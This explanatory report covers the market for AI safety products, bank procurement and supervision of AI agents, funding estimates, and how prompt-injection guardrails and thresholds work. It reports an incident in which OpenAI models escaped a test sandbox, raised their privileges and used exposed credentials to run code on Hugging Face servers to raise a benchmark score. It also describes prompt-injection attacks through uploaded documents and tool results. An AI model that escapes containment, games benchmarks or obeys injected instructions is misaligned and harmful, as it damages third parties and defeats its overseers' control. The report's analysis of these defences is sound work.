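# The market for AI safety products, and whether safety is becoming a standard requirement for buying AI

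## What AI safety products are and what a standard requirement would look like

An AI safety product is a product or service whose main purpose is to measure, limit or document harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems. The category includes tests, filters, monitoring and record-keeping software, audits, certificates and insurance policies. The sellers, many of them young companies, sell mainly to other businesses: developers of AI models, software companies that build applications on those models, and organisations that use the applications. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory that the company updates, listed 457 vendors in 14 categories in October 2026. Prompt Security sells such products itself and benefits if the field looks large.

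A standard requirement, or baseline, is a condition that a seller must ordinarily meet before a buyer will consider its offer. A product can have many sellers and rising sales without being a standard requirement. For example, a bank might buy a filter for its own chatbot because it fears embarrassment, but never ask its suppliers to have one.

### A bank buys a customer-service agent

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to handle customers' messages. An AI agent can take actions through tools as well as answer questions. The bank buys the agent from a software company (the application vendor), and the agent runs on a language model from a third company (the model developer). It can look up an account, explain a charge, open a dispute and refund a small fee. But it could also quote the wrong overdraft rate, show one customer another's balance, or obey instructions that a fraudster has hidden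 in an uploaded document, which is an attack called prompt injection.

Some safety work happens before the vendor starts writing code. Interpretability researchers at the model developer study the model's internal computations to explain, predict or change its behaviour. For instance, they might look for an internal signal that accompanies invented answers and try to weaken it. The bank never sees this work, and could repeat it only if the developer had released the model's weights, because the method requires access to those internal computations.

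The developer also tests the model, but the vendor has to test again because the finished agent has tools and instructions that the model alone lacked. An evaluation is a repeatable test that produces an error rate. The vendor might write 500 customer questions with correct answers from the bank's fee schedule, count the agent's errors, and run the same questions after every change. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. They might pose as a locked-out customer, plant an instruction in a PDF, or argue for a refund above the limit. Red teaming produces examples of failure, and if it finds none, how much that shows depends on how hard the testers tried.

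Once the agent is live, guardrails check the text it receives and produces and the actions it takes. They block, change or flag some of these, such as a refund above the limit. Monitoring software tracks the agent's behaviour over weeks and alerts staff when it changes. The same company often sells both testing and live protection. One example is Straiker, a start-up listed in the trade magazine article *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), whose investors include Citi Ventures.

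The bank also needs records. AI governance software keeps an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, including their risks, approvals and history. The entry for this agent would list its owner, the data it may read, the actions it may take, and when a person must step in.

The last group of products provides assurance, which is evidence that a claim about an AI system is true. These products are for outsiders such as the bank, its supervisor and its insurer, who all have to rely on claims by companies that profit from the sale. One way to produce assurance is an audit, in which an independent party with access to non-public information checks an organisation's claims against a standard. A certificate summarises the result for the vendor to show to customers.

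Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, draw on accounting to distinguish the two terms more sharply. In their usage, an audit looks for faults in outcomes, mostly after launch. Assurance also examines the process behind the outcomes, continues through the system's whole life and aims to improve it. For the bank, an audit of outcomes might find that the agent quoted the right fee in 98 of 100 conversations in March, but only examining the process would reveal whether the vendor repeats that check when the model developer ships a new version. Kim and colleagues describe standard training and accreditation for AI auditors as nascent, and they tried their own method on just two systems. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* includes a call for third-party accreditation of AI agents before they move customers' money.

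Insurance pays out when the other measures fail. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, cites a count by Gallagher Re and MIT showing that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been small, so the percentage overstates the change. The piece also notes that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. An insurer that fills such a gap has its own reason to want test results before it sets a price.

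Companies rarely publish budget lines this fine, so the likely budgets in the table are inferences from which department uses each product.

| Product | When it enters | Who usually pays | Likely budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | While the developer trains and studies the model | Model developer | Research |
| Evaluation and red teaming | Before launch and after each change | Developer for the model, vendor for the agent, sometimes the bank for a second opinion | Engineering or security testing |
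| Guardrails and monitoring | During every live conversation | Vendor or bank | Running costs of the product, or IT security |
| Governance software | From first proposal to retirement | Bank | Risk and compliance |
| Audit and certification | Before signing and at intervals afterwards | Usually the vendor | Compliance, in effect a cost of selling |
| Insurance | At signing and renewal | Vendor or bank for the premium, insurer for any checks before it quotes | Insurance, or the insurer's underwriting |

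Governments and philanthropic foundations also pay for AI safety work, but their spending does not appear on the bank's invoices. Governments fund public testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and buy safety products for their own agencies. Foundations support interpretability research and non-profit evaluators, whose findings benefit many people but give no single customer enough reason to pay.

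### Safety, security and reliability

Suppose the agent shows a customer somebody else's balance. The bank's security team will treat this as a breach if a fraudster caused it with a hidden instruction, while engineers will treat it as a reliability bug if the agent matched the wrong name. The person whose balance leaked suffers the same harm either way. Safety in the broad sense covers both cases, as well as harm without any breach or malfunction, such as when an agent working as designed gives bad advice to a customer in debt.

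Products can fit more than one of these categories because one mechanism often detects problems with different causes. AariaSec, a start-up listed in Prompt Security's directory, sells software that learns how each agent normally uses tools and data and raises an alarm when that pattern changes, whether because of a hijacker or gradual drift. AGAT Software, also listed there, combines protection against data theft with reduction of hallucinations (confident false answers), which are a reliability problem.

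*All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market*, from the market-research vendor New Market Pitch, includes evaluation, red teaming, monitoring, guardrails and governance in the category. It excludes general cybersecurity, general compliance and ordinary content moderation unless the seller designed the product for the behaviour of AI models or for threats specific to AI. This rule is sensible but hard to apply. The list includes GetReal Security, which detects deepfakes and so protects people from other people's AI, and Keycard, which gives agents access rights for particular tasks. A stricter reading would exclude GetReal Security and might exclude Keycard.

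Many sellers now describe their products as "security". ActiveFence began in 2018 and became known for trust and safety, which means finding hate, fraud and abuse on online platforms. Prompt Security says it has pivoted to AI model security and renamed itself Alice. Sellers seldom explain such choices, but they have a clear incentive, because a large company already has a head of information security who has a budget and is used to buying from start-ups. Resellers also serve that person. Alspach quotes the vice president for cybersecurity at Presidio, a large reseller, on how the firm decides which young AI security companies to present to its clients. "Governance" suits compliance departments, while "evaluation" or "observability" suits engineers. "Safety" appeals most to model developers, public institutes and foundations.

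Labels are therefore weak evidence of what a buyer demands, because that depends on the wording of the obligation. A contract that calls for "security testing" may or may not require the vendor to test for prompt injection, and it probably does not require anyone to check the quoted fees.

### How the bank buys

Procurement is how an organisation chooses, contracts with and checks its suppliers. For software it usually has four steps. The buyer first writes down its requirements, often in a solicitation that invites offers. It then sends interested suppliers a questionnaire and asks for documents. Next it negotiates a contract, and afterwards it checks, or should check, that the supplier keeps its promises.

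The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued in June 2023, sets out these steps for US banks in unusual detail. In the planning stage the bank works out what the agent will do, how it could harm customers, what it will cost and how the bank would replace it. If the bank wants red teaming or guardrails, this is the time to put them in the solicitation.

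The next step is due diligence, for which the agencies list fourteen things to look into, from ownership and finances to insurance and reliance on subcontractors. The bank may ask for vulnerability and penetration test results, certificates, and System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, in which an outside auditor examines a supplier's internal controls. None of the fourteen items mentions AI. A red-team report on the agent fits easily under information security, next to the penetration test, but an evaluation of whether the agent quotes fees correctly has no obvious place. This gives sellers another reason to prefer the security label.

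The contract can give the bank the right to audit the vendor and require repairs, and it can specify who pays the audit fees. The Federal Reserve and other banking agencies also suggest terms on insurance, prompt notice of breaches and subcontractors. A flow-down term requires a supplier to impose the same condition on its own suppliers. Flow-down terms matter a great deal here because the developer knows the most about the underlying model, and the bank has no contract with the developer. The bank then monitors the vendor for as long as the relationship lasts.

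In practice, banks often lack the bargaining power to get audit rights or test results from large providers of cloud computing and AI, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026). There are few such providers, so a bank cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere. Four trade groups published the paper in May 2026 after a discussion with banks, technology companies (including Anthropic) and current and former regulators. The groups want examiners to stop faulting banks for failing to get information that suppliers won't provide, so they have an interest in describing banks as weak. But the agencies themselves had recognized that suppliers may refuse to share information, and they advised banks in that position to find other evidence, add controls or choose another supplier.

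Official guidance gives the banks some leverage. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, banks show reluctant vendors the relevant passage and ask again, and they worry that they would lose this argument if the text became shorter and vaguer. They would also like a common questionnaire, so that thousands of banks don't have to ask the same few vendors much the same questions. The trade groups want a bank to be responsible for overseeing only its direct supplier, not the supplier's subcontractors. If regulators agree, the bank in the example would have to judge how well its vendor supervises the model developer, but would not have to examine the developer itself. The bank would then get evidence about the model only if the vendor had secured it in its own contract with the developer.

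A supplier check done before signing also goes out of date quickly when the model keeps changing. The trade groups therefore favour continuous monitoring and "circuit breakers". These are controls and contract rights that let a bank isolate a failing system and switch to a substitute. This gives companies that sell monitoring a strong argument, though the trade groups add that real-time monitoring tools are still relatively new.

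Bank supervisors have also pushed banks to manage AI risks, without making rules. Banks have mostly handled AI under two older frameworks, which the Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* explains: model risk management for the complex models behind decisions such as credit approvals, and third-party risk management for outside technology suppliers. In April 2026 the agencies revised the model risk management guidance and left out generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also says that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance.

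By June, examiners were nonetheless questioning banks about AI vendors, subcontractors, guardrails and "kill switches" in routine examinations (The Daily Record, 2026). In September, the umbrella group of the state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three top US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

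In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that explicitly covers customer service. It follows an executive order in calling AI "Super Intelligence." One of its six pillars is assurance, which includes testing, vendor risk and internal audit. The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple agent that can start a payment may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text, so in the example the power to refund fees matters more than how sophisticated the model is. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), stresses that the document creates no enforceable requirements for banks. Still, banks have good reason to ask their vendors the questions they expect from examiners.

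### Four tests

Since pressure of this kind can exist without any fixed condition of sale, four questions help to tell a standard requirement from an optional extra:

1. Do buyers write the demand into solicitations, contracts or supplier rules?
2. Does a seller without the product or evidence lose the sale?
3. Does anyone check evidence beyond a signed statement?
4. Does the demand hold across sectors, or only for a few buyers?

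The first question is the easiest to answer because there are documents to check. To count, the text must name something specific that a seller can provide, such as an evaluation report or a right to audit. A general promise to use AI responsibly does not count, nor does a survey in which executives call safety important.

The second is the hardest to verify because buyers seldom publish their reasons for rejecting a supplier. A pass/fail condition in a solicitation is good evidence, as is a documented case of a buyer rejecting a supplier. A small vendor may lose a bank's business because it lacks a certificate, while a dominant model developer refuses the same request and keeps the customer. A condition that binds only sellers with little market power is at most partly a standard requirement.

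On the third, an independent audit report is enough if it covers the relevant risks, but a ticked box in a questionnaire is not. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies advise banks to consider whether the scope of a SOC report is relevant to the service on offer. A sound report on who can enter the vendor's data centre doesn't show whether the agent would follow instructions in a fraudster's PDF.

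The fourth question is included to avoid generalising from banks, which have examiners who ask about their suppliers. Most software buyers have no such examiners. If only banks demanded safety, a few sellers could still build a respectable business, but a hospital or a retailer might buy an agent without anyone asking about safety.

The bank's contract may well include audit rights, and the bank can check auditors' reports. But federal guidance does not require it to demand tests of the agent's behaviour, and the largest AI providers can refuse a request and still make the sale.

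## How much money the category attracts and why it has grown

Estimates of what investors put into AI safety companies in 2025 range from $626 million to $19 billion, mostly because they cover different companies. The estimates are of venture funding, in which investors buy shares in a young company and hope to sell them later for more. A start-up raises this money in rounds, usually a small seed round followed by a Series A, a Series B and so on. The size of a round reflects what investors expect, so a company can raise $100 million before any bank has made its product a condition of buying AI.

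### What the totals include

The lowest figures come from *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), by the vendor New Market Pitch. It counts only companies with more than 80% of their activity in measuring, limiting or governing the risks of AI systems. It leaves out general cybersecurity companies and the frontier labs, which develop the most advanced models. It found $369 million raised in 20 rounds in 2024, $626 million in 25 rounds in 2025, and $439 million in 9 rounds in the first months of 2026.

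Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* gives a higher figure of more than $927 million for investment in AI safety, security and assurance. It counts this as part of "safety tech", a term that used to mean tools that protect people online, such as age checks and content moderation. It puts investment in all safety tech at $1.1 billion in 2025, up from $792 million in 2024. If the AI figure also covers 2025, as the announcement implies but doesn't quite state, the rest of safety tech received only about $170 million. Paladin, which commissioned the research from the consultancy PUBLIC, invests in cybersecurity and AI companies and gains if the field looks large.

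PUBLIC's *International State of Safety Tech* (2025) counts $2.7 billion in funding across 195 deals since 2023. Subtracting the 2024 and 2025 totals leaves roughly $0.8 billion for 2023, so funding was flat in 2024 and jumped in 2025. The report also widened its definition of safety tech in 2025 to include AI safety, fraud prevention and identity. Some of the jump is probably real, but nobody can tell how much unless PUBLIC also recounted 2024 under the new definition.

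Funding totals for "AI security" are larger still. Software Strategies Blog, using data from the start-up database Crunchbase, counted $2.16 billion in Series A to C rounds in 2024 and $6.34 billion in 2025. But $1.9 billion of the money went to 44 companies in networking and "zero trust" (an approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they log in), and most of that business would exist without AI.

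The phrase also covers companies that use AI to do ordinary security work. Zabelin (2025) found that AI companies made up 50.5% of the world's cybersecurity venture deals in 2025, in *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook. One company interviewed for the analysis, 7AI, had raised $130 million for software that investigates security alerts. Another interviewee, the head of the security firm Cracken, distinguishes "AI for security" from "security for AI". The 50.5% includes both, but only security for AI belongs in a count of AI safety products.

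The $19 billion comes from NeuronFeed's *Best AI Safety Tools* (2026), a directory of 22 companies that had raised $136.9 billion over all years. The list includes Pano AI, which detects wildfires. Anthropic raised $133.1 billion of the total, and Safe Superintelligence, a lab that has no product yet, raised $3 billion. Recursive Superintelligence, which wants to build AI that keeps improving itself, raised $650 million. The twelve other companies with a listed amount together raised about $106 million, less than 0.1% of the total.

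A funding total that includes Anthropic mostly measures demand for AI in general, because Anthropic's investors are mainly paying for the computing power to train general-purpose models, which it then sells. In the example of the bank's customer-service agent, Anthropic would be the developer of the model that the evaluations and guardrails check. The argument for counting it is that it does safety research and presents itself as a safety company.

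New Market Pitch's figures imply three different totals for the last quarter of 2025, so definitions don't explain all the differences between estimates. *What is the latest update in the AI safety market?* lists 2 deals worth $159 million, nearly all of it from a $150 million round by LMArena, which compares AI models. A later list from the vendor moves that round to January 2026 but still has 11 deals worth $137.5 million in the quarter. The rounds in its trends study add up to 7 deals and $61.5 million. The vendor also tracks "AI governance" separately, and *What are the fundraising trends in the AI governance market?* (2026) lists 13 deals worth $337.6 million in early 2026. That is more deals than the vendor found for all of AI safety in those months, even though its definition of AI safety includes governance.

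New Market Pitch's figures for guardrails are just as unstable. In May 2026, it had found no guardrail deals so far that year. In September, it counted 56 and made guardrails the leading category, with $626 million. Some of this may be new money, but New Market Pitch puts each company in only one category, so a company that fits more than one can switch categories without changing its product. In May, it put AIM Intelligence, which sells both red teaming and guardrails, under red teaming, and WitnessAI, which controls what companies' AI agents may do, under monitoring.

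*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's technology department (DSIT), counts firms rather than funding. It estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the country, of which 84 specialise in it. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified businesses and 33 companies that do the work in-house. Together, the 524 firms add about £1.01 billion a year to the economy, including £0.36 billion from the specialists.

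Ten months later the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeated the count of 524 sellers and the £1.01 billion figure, but raised the possible size of the market in 2035 from £6.53 billion to £18.8 billion. The lower forecast extends the growth of the previous five years, while the higher one assumes that barriers to AI adoption fall. The increase therefore reflects different assumptions, not a new count of sellers.

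### One list of rounds, recomputed

The New Market Pitch list names each round it includes, which makes it easier to see how individual companies affect the total. It contains 33 rounds worth $817 million for the five quarters from January 2025 to March 2026. The table shows how the total changes depending on which companies are counted. LMArena ranks models largely by which answers people prefer, so it could be called a quality business rather than a safety business. Keycard (access rights for agents) and GetReal Security (deepfake detection) are the borderline cases mentioned earlier. The list omits Goodfire, an interpretability company that raised $150 million in February 2026.

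| Change to the list | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | $817 million |
| Remove LMArena | 32 | $667 million |
| Remove LMArena, Keycard and GetReal Security | 30 | $612 million |
| Keep all 33 and add Goodfire | 34 | $967 million |
| Keep all 33 and add Goodfire and Anthropic's round of February 2026 | 35 | $31 billion |

Reasonable estimates of the total range from $612 million to $967 million, a difference of more than half. Including Anthropic's single $30 billion round would make all the other decisions about what to count irrelevant. Including a large security company can have a similar but smaller effect. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026) classifies Cyera, which protects companies' data, as an AI security company and reports that it raised $600 million in June 2026 and another $400 million in September. That is more in about four months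 than the 33 listed rounds raised in fifteen months.

The list also has gaps that no definition explains. New Market Pitch's study of trends covers the same fifteen months and also contains 33 rounds, but they add up to $1.06 billion, and only 19 rounds appear on both lists. For example, the $817 million list omits the $100 million seed round that LMArena raised in May 2025, although it includes the company's later round. Merging the two lists gives 47 rounds and about $1.23 billion, roughly 50% more than the $817 million, so any single list of this kind probably misses a good deal.

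Not all of this money comes from outside investors. Airia, which sells security and governance software for AI, raised $100 million from its own co-founder. That was 43% of the third-quarter 2025 funding on the $817 million list. The co-founder may well be right about the market, but the round isn't evidence that anyone else agrees.

### More AI security start-ups, and fewer, larger rounds

DataTribe, an early-stage investor in cybersecurity, uses PitchBook's data to sort US seed deals in its field into categories. It applies the same method every quarter, so its counts are more useful for judging a trend than a one-off total. In the second quarter of 2026, AI security was the largest category, with close to a quarter of the deals, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). Its share rose to more than a third in the third quarter,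 according to Zorz's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). DataTribe counts start-ups that use AI to run security operations separately, so this figure avoids the main flaw in PitchBook's 50.5%.

AI security went from a quarter of cybersecurity seed deals to a third, and this was not just because there were fewer deals overall. The total fell in both quarters, but only slightly in the third, so the number of AI security deals rose by roughly 25% or more. DataTribe says the overall decline may be ordinary variation. These figures count deals, so they don't show how many dollars the category received.

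The money in later rounds is going to fewer companies. New Market Pitch found that the three largest AI safety rounds made up 38% of the money in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 82% in early 2026. The median round fell from about $18 million to $9 million, then rose to $30 million. The early 2026 group has only nine rounds, so one or two deals could change its median a lot.

Venture funding in general is also becoming more concentrated. Rounds of $100 million or more took 81% of all US venture dollars in the second quarter, more than double their share at the start of 2018, according to DataTribe figures reported by Help Net Security. In the third quarter, cybersecurity funding rose about 50% from the previous quarter while the number of deals fell at every stage, according to *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026). The concentration in AI safety therefore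 doesn't by itself show that investors have found the category's winners.

Britain is a partial exception. Its dedicated cybersecurity companies raised £184 million in 47 deals in 2025, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). That was 11% less than the year before, and small firms' share of the money rose, according to a summary by AI Shield Daily (2026). Although investment in the wider sector fell, the number of UK firms selling security for AI systems grew 68% to 111, and 32 of them do nothing else. Some of that growth probably comes from better searching, which the researchers say helped raise their count of cybersecurity firms as a whole.

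The many American start-ups that have just raised a seed round will have a harder time raising the next one. Zorz reports that the number of US Series A deals has been roughly flat since early 2025, while the number of seed-funded companies keeps growing. DataTribe now associates a strong Series A with about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, up from the old rule of thumb of $1 million. Many young AI security companies will therefore soon have to show that customers pay for their products, which would be better evidence of demand than funding totals.

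### Five explanations for the growth

Investors, analysts and sellers attribute the growth to a general boom in venture funding, the arrival of AI agents, incidents and attacks, regulation, and the prospect of profitable exits. The funding boom probably explains most of the increase in dollars invested. The arrival of agents best explains which new companies get money.

US start-ups in all sectors raised $187.25 billion in seed to Series E rounds in the first nine months of 2026, nearly twice the 2025 level, according to Zorz. Funding for AI safety companies rose 152%, according to one reported figure, to 2.52 times its earlier level. Because the whole market also grew, the category's share of venture money rose much less, by about a quarter if the market doubled (2.52 / 2 = 1.26) or about a third if "nearly twice" means 1.9 times.

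The calculation is rough because the AI safety figure is worldwide, the venture figure covers only the United States, and the two periods differ. The difference in geography may not matter much, since North American companies took 97% of the dollars that New Market Pitch counted in early 2026. The choice of months matters more. The vendor reports that funding more than quadrupled, from $96 million "through May 2025" to $439 million a year later. But according to its own table, the $96 million excludes May 2025, when LMArena raised its $100 million seed round and two other companies raised $18.5 million. Including that month would more than double the starting figure.

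The boom was also very uneven. PitchBook (2026) put US venture funding in the first quarter at $267.2 billion, a total that includes later rounds than DataTribe's, and found that it would have been 73.2% lower without the five largest deals. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion. An ordinary seller of guardrails did not see a boom of that size, so any growth it had should be judged against a lower benchmark than the national total.

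A general boom can't explain the shift within cybersecurity either, so something more specific must have attracted those investors. In the third quarter, seed deals across all sectors reached their highest number in about three years, but cybersecurity seed deals fell while AI security still gained.

#### AI agents

DataTribe's data point strongly to agents as a reason for the growth. All but one of the AI security companies that raised seed money in the second quarter of 2026 were working on the security of agents, as were most of those in the third. In the New Market Pitch table, the descriptions mention agents for none of the 20 rounds in 2024, 5 of the 25 in 2025, and 5 of the 9 in early 2026. Some of this increase is relabelling. For example, Noma Security's description refers to generative AI applications in 2024 and to agents in 2025. But relabelling on this scale would itself suggest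 that sellers think customers and investors are worried about agents.

The worry is reasonable because an agent with access to email or payments can do damage that a chatbot can't, and companies built their existing controls for people. An employee logs in to an account and hesitates when something looks odd, whereas agents can appear by the thousand and act within seconds. Help Net Security reports that about a quarter of agents in use can create other agents and pass on their access rights. The same article puts the rate of security incidents below 20% where agents had only the access they needed, and above two thirds where they had more. Organisations that restrict access carefully are probably careful in other ways too, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference.

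The evidence that agents caused the growth comes mainly from the number of new companies, and less from the amount of money raised. The five rounds of early 2026 whose descriptions mention agents brought in $103 million, less than a quarter of the total. LMArena and Goodfire, whose descriptions don't mention agents, raised 68% of the total, though their investors may still have had agents in mind.

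#### Incidents and attacks

One incident in 2026 showed unusually clearly why companies might buy AI safety products. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 and an unreleased successor, had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for tests, and reached the production servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Help Net Security, the models were trying to get a better benchmark score. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox software, gave themselves higher privileges, and used exposed credentials to run code on Hugging Face's system. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

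No hostile person directed this attack, and the victim was a third party. Companies have reason to buy monitoring because a model developer's own containment may fail and somebody else's agent may turn up on their servers. Help Net Security also describes a smaller, simpler case from the end of May, in which someone hijacked an Instagram account dating from the Obama White House by requesting a password reset through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery. The system never checked whether the person's email address was the one linked to the account.

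Incidents seem more likely to have sped up the growth than to have started it, because most of it came too early for them to explain. Funding had been rising since 2024, and AI security was already the largest category of cybersecurity seed deals in the second quarter, before OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure could help explain the further jump in the third quarter, although investors had probably begun negotiating many of those deals earlier.

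AI-assisted attacks increased later still. In late November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). That could affect funding from the fourth quarter onwards, but it cannot explain the large rounds of January and February. The centre added that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A company that follows this advice may spend more on ordinary security without spending anything on guardrails for its own AI.

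#### Regulation

Paladin Capital Group gives regulation a large role in the growth and calls 2025 the year governments began to enforce online safety laws. Those laws mostly concern harmful content and children's access to it, and they make age checks compulsory in Britain, the EU, Australia and more than 20 US states. But legal duties do not seem to have decided where the money went, because identity and age assurance was only the third-largest category of investment, well behind AI safety, where far fewer firm duties applied.

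The figures for governance software, the product closest to legal compliance, show opposite trends. In New Market Pitch's study of AI safety trends, the share of funding going to "AI Risk Platforms", a category that includes most governance software, fell from about 41% in 2025 to 9% in early 2026, even as deadlines under the EU's AI Act drew nearer. But New Market Pitch's separate count of the governance market shows funding rising almost sixfold, from $57 million in early 2025 to $337.6 million a year later. One of these trends must owe a lot to how the companies were sorted. European companies received less than 1% of AI safety funding in early 2026, but this is weak evidence about the Act's effect, since American start-ups can sell compliance software in Europe.

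Research with buyers suggests that the law mattered less to them than their reputations, at least in 2024. According to the economic analysis in the DSIT report, most British users of AI assurance mainly wanted to protect their reputations, and uncertainty about future rules held back demand. Some buyers did look to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits when buying assurance. A year later Andrew Schoka, a co-founder of the security start-up Hardshell AI, told Zabelin that early spending had been largely reactive and that new rules were starting to make companies act sooner. Schoka sells such protection, but the account is plausible. If it is right, regulation is more a cause of future growth than of past growth.

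#### Profitable exits

Venture investors make money at an exit, when they sell their shares, usually because a larger company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock exchange. Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole, told Zorz that investors favour anything labelled AI because they believe that is where the exits will be. Recent deals gave them some encouragement, as buyers spent $96 billion on cybersecurity companies in 400 deals in 2025, according to figures from the advisory firm Momentum Cyber cited in Software Strategies Blog (2026).

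The timing fits, since these purchases came before the big rounds of early 2026. The size is harder to judge because much of the money went to ordinary security. Returns are hard to interpret for the same reason. Zabelin found that AI-driven cybersecurity companies earned investors higher multiples than other cybersecurity companies for four years running, but the AI-driven group includes both companies that protect AI and companies that merely use it.

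Acquisitions in 2026 were closer to the category. Cisco bought Astrix and 1Password bought Apono, both to add identity management for agents and machines to larger products. In July, Cyera announced a deal valued at $1 billion to buy Oasis Security, another identity company, a month after raising $600 million and two months before raising another $400 million. If Cyera used some of that money for the purchase, its investors were in effect paying for the exit of Oasis's investors, and the same dollars would count both as new funding and as evidence that such funding is profitable.

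Acquisitions also distort the funding counts, because a start-up stops raising its own rounds once a larger company buys it. This may partly explain why guardrail companies were missing from the New Market Pitch figures in early 2026. Care expects cloud platforms and model providers to absorb several kinds of AI security product, including standalone detection of prompt injection. In that case, investors could profit by selling a guardrail company to a platform even if no customer ever made a separate guardrail a condition of purchase.

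## Lakera and the purchase of guardrail start-ups by security companies

In September 2025 Check Point, an Israeli network security company, agreed to buy Lakera, a Swiss start-up with 70 employees whose main product was a guardrail. Between 2024 and 2026, security companies bought at least ten other start-ups that protect AI systems. Cloud companies and model developers also offer their own filters, some of them free. Guardrails could therefore end up in nearly every AI application even if few customers decide to buy one.

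### How a guardrail works

A guardrail checks the messages that pass between an application and its model. When a customer writes to the bank's agent, the application first sends a copy of the message to the guardrail service and waits for the result. It can also have the model's answer checked before the customer sees it. Agents need more checks because hidden instructions can arrive through tools too, so Lakera's service also screens the text that tools return, the tool descriptions given to the model, and the model's calls to the tools. At the bank, the guardrail would scan an uploaded PDF before the model read it and check a refund request before it reached the payment system.

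Many companies connect their applications, models and guardrails through a gateway, which is software that passes requests from applications to models and can log or refuse them. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, has a Lakera plug-in that can scan the prompt, the answer or both. By default it scans only the prompt, so the guardrail would not check an answer that contained another customer's balance.

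The guardrail uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. Developers train them on examples of attacks and ordinary messages until they score the attacks high and the rest low. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI*, a page of instructions for another gateway, includes a sample response from 2024 that scores one text 0.999 for prompt injection and 0.0 for jailbreak, which is an attempt to talk a model out of its own rules. The 0.999 means that the text strongly resembles known attacks, not that 999 out of 1,000 such texts are attacks, because that share also depends on how common attacks are.

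A threshold determines which scores the guardrail flags. *Policies*, part of Lakera's product documentation, describes four levels. At L1 the guardrail flags only detections made with very high confidence, so it raises few false alarms but misses more attacks. At L4, the default, which Check Point calls "paranoid", it flags anything that might be an attack. Check Point warns customers to adjust this default if they want to avoid a high rate of false alarms. Customers can set a different level for each application and preview the effect on their past traffic. The documentation gives no measured error rates, only phrases such as "some false positives", so customers have to find out the rates from their own traffic.

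The service returns a "flagged" value of true or false, as the sample in Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* shows. It is then up to the application to block the text, ask the user to confirm, or just record the event. In "detect" mode the value is always false, but the service keeps a record of what it found. This is a sensible way to try out a guardrail without annoying customers, though a company can run one this way for months without blocking any attacks.

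Each check adds delay, which grows with the length of the text and the number of classifiers. Check Point reduces it by splitting long texts and checking the pieces in parallel. Fiddler AI, a competitor, says its filter adds less than 80 milliseconds (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). Users wouldn't notice one such delay, but an agent may need many checks to answer one question. If it makes five tool calls, and the guardrail checks the question, each call, each result and the final answer, the twelve checks could add up to almost a second. An application can hide part of the delay by letting the model start work during the check and holding back the answer until the check is finished, but an action such as a refund can't start until then.

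Each check also costs money because it runs at least one extra model. At a hypothetical price of $0.20 per thousand checks, screening a million prompts a day would cost $200 a day with one check per prompt and $2,400 with twelve. False alarms can easily cost more than the checks.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives a million prompts a day, 100 of which are attacks. Its guardrail catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. Those rates would look excellent to a prospective buyer.

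| | Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary prompts | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Fewer than one in a hundred alarms is real (95 / 10,094 = 0.9%). If the company blocks everything the guardrail flags, it turns away about 10,000 legitimate prompts a day to stop 95 attacks. If its staff instead spend one minute reviewing each alarm, the work takes about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

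The same guardrail would look far better in a test with 500 attacks and 500 ordinary prompts. It would catch 475 attacks and raise 5 false alarms, so 99% of its alarms would be right. The improvement would come entirely from the higher share of attacks. A single accuracy score is therefore nearly useless for comparing products, and a buyer needs the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic like its own.

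A more lenient threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose it cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the number of attacks caught from 95 to 80. The staff would have about 1,080 alarms to review, and roughly one in 13 would be real, but 20 attacks would get through instead of 5. For half of all alarms to be real with 95 attacks still caught, the guardrail could wrongly flag only about one ordinary prompt in 10,500.

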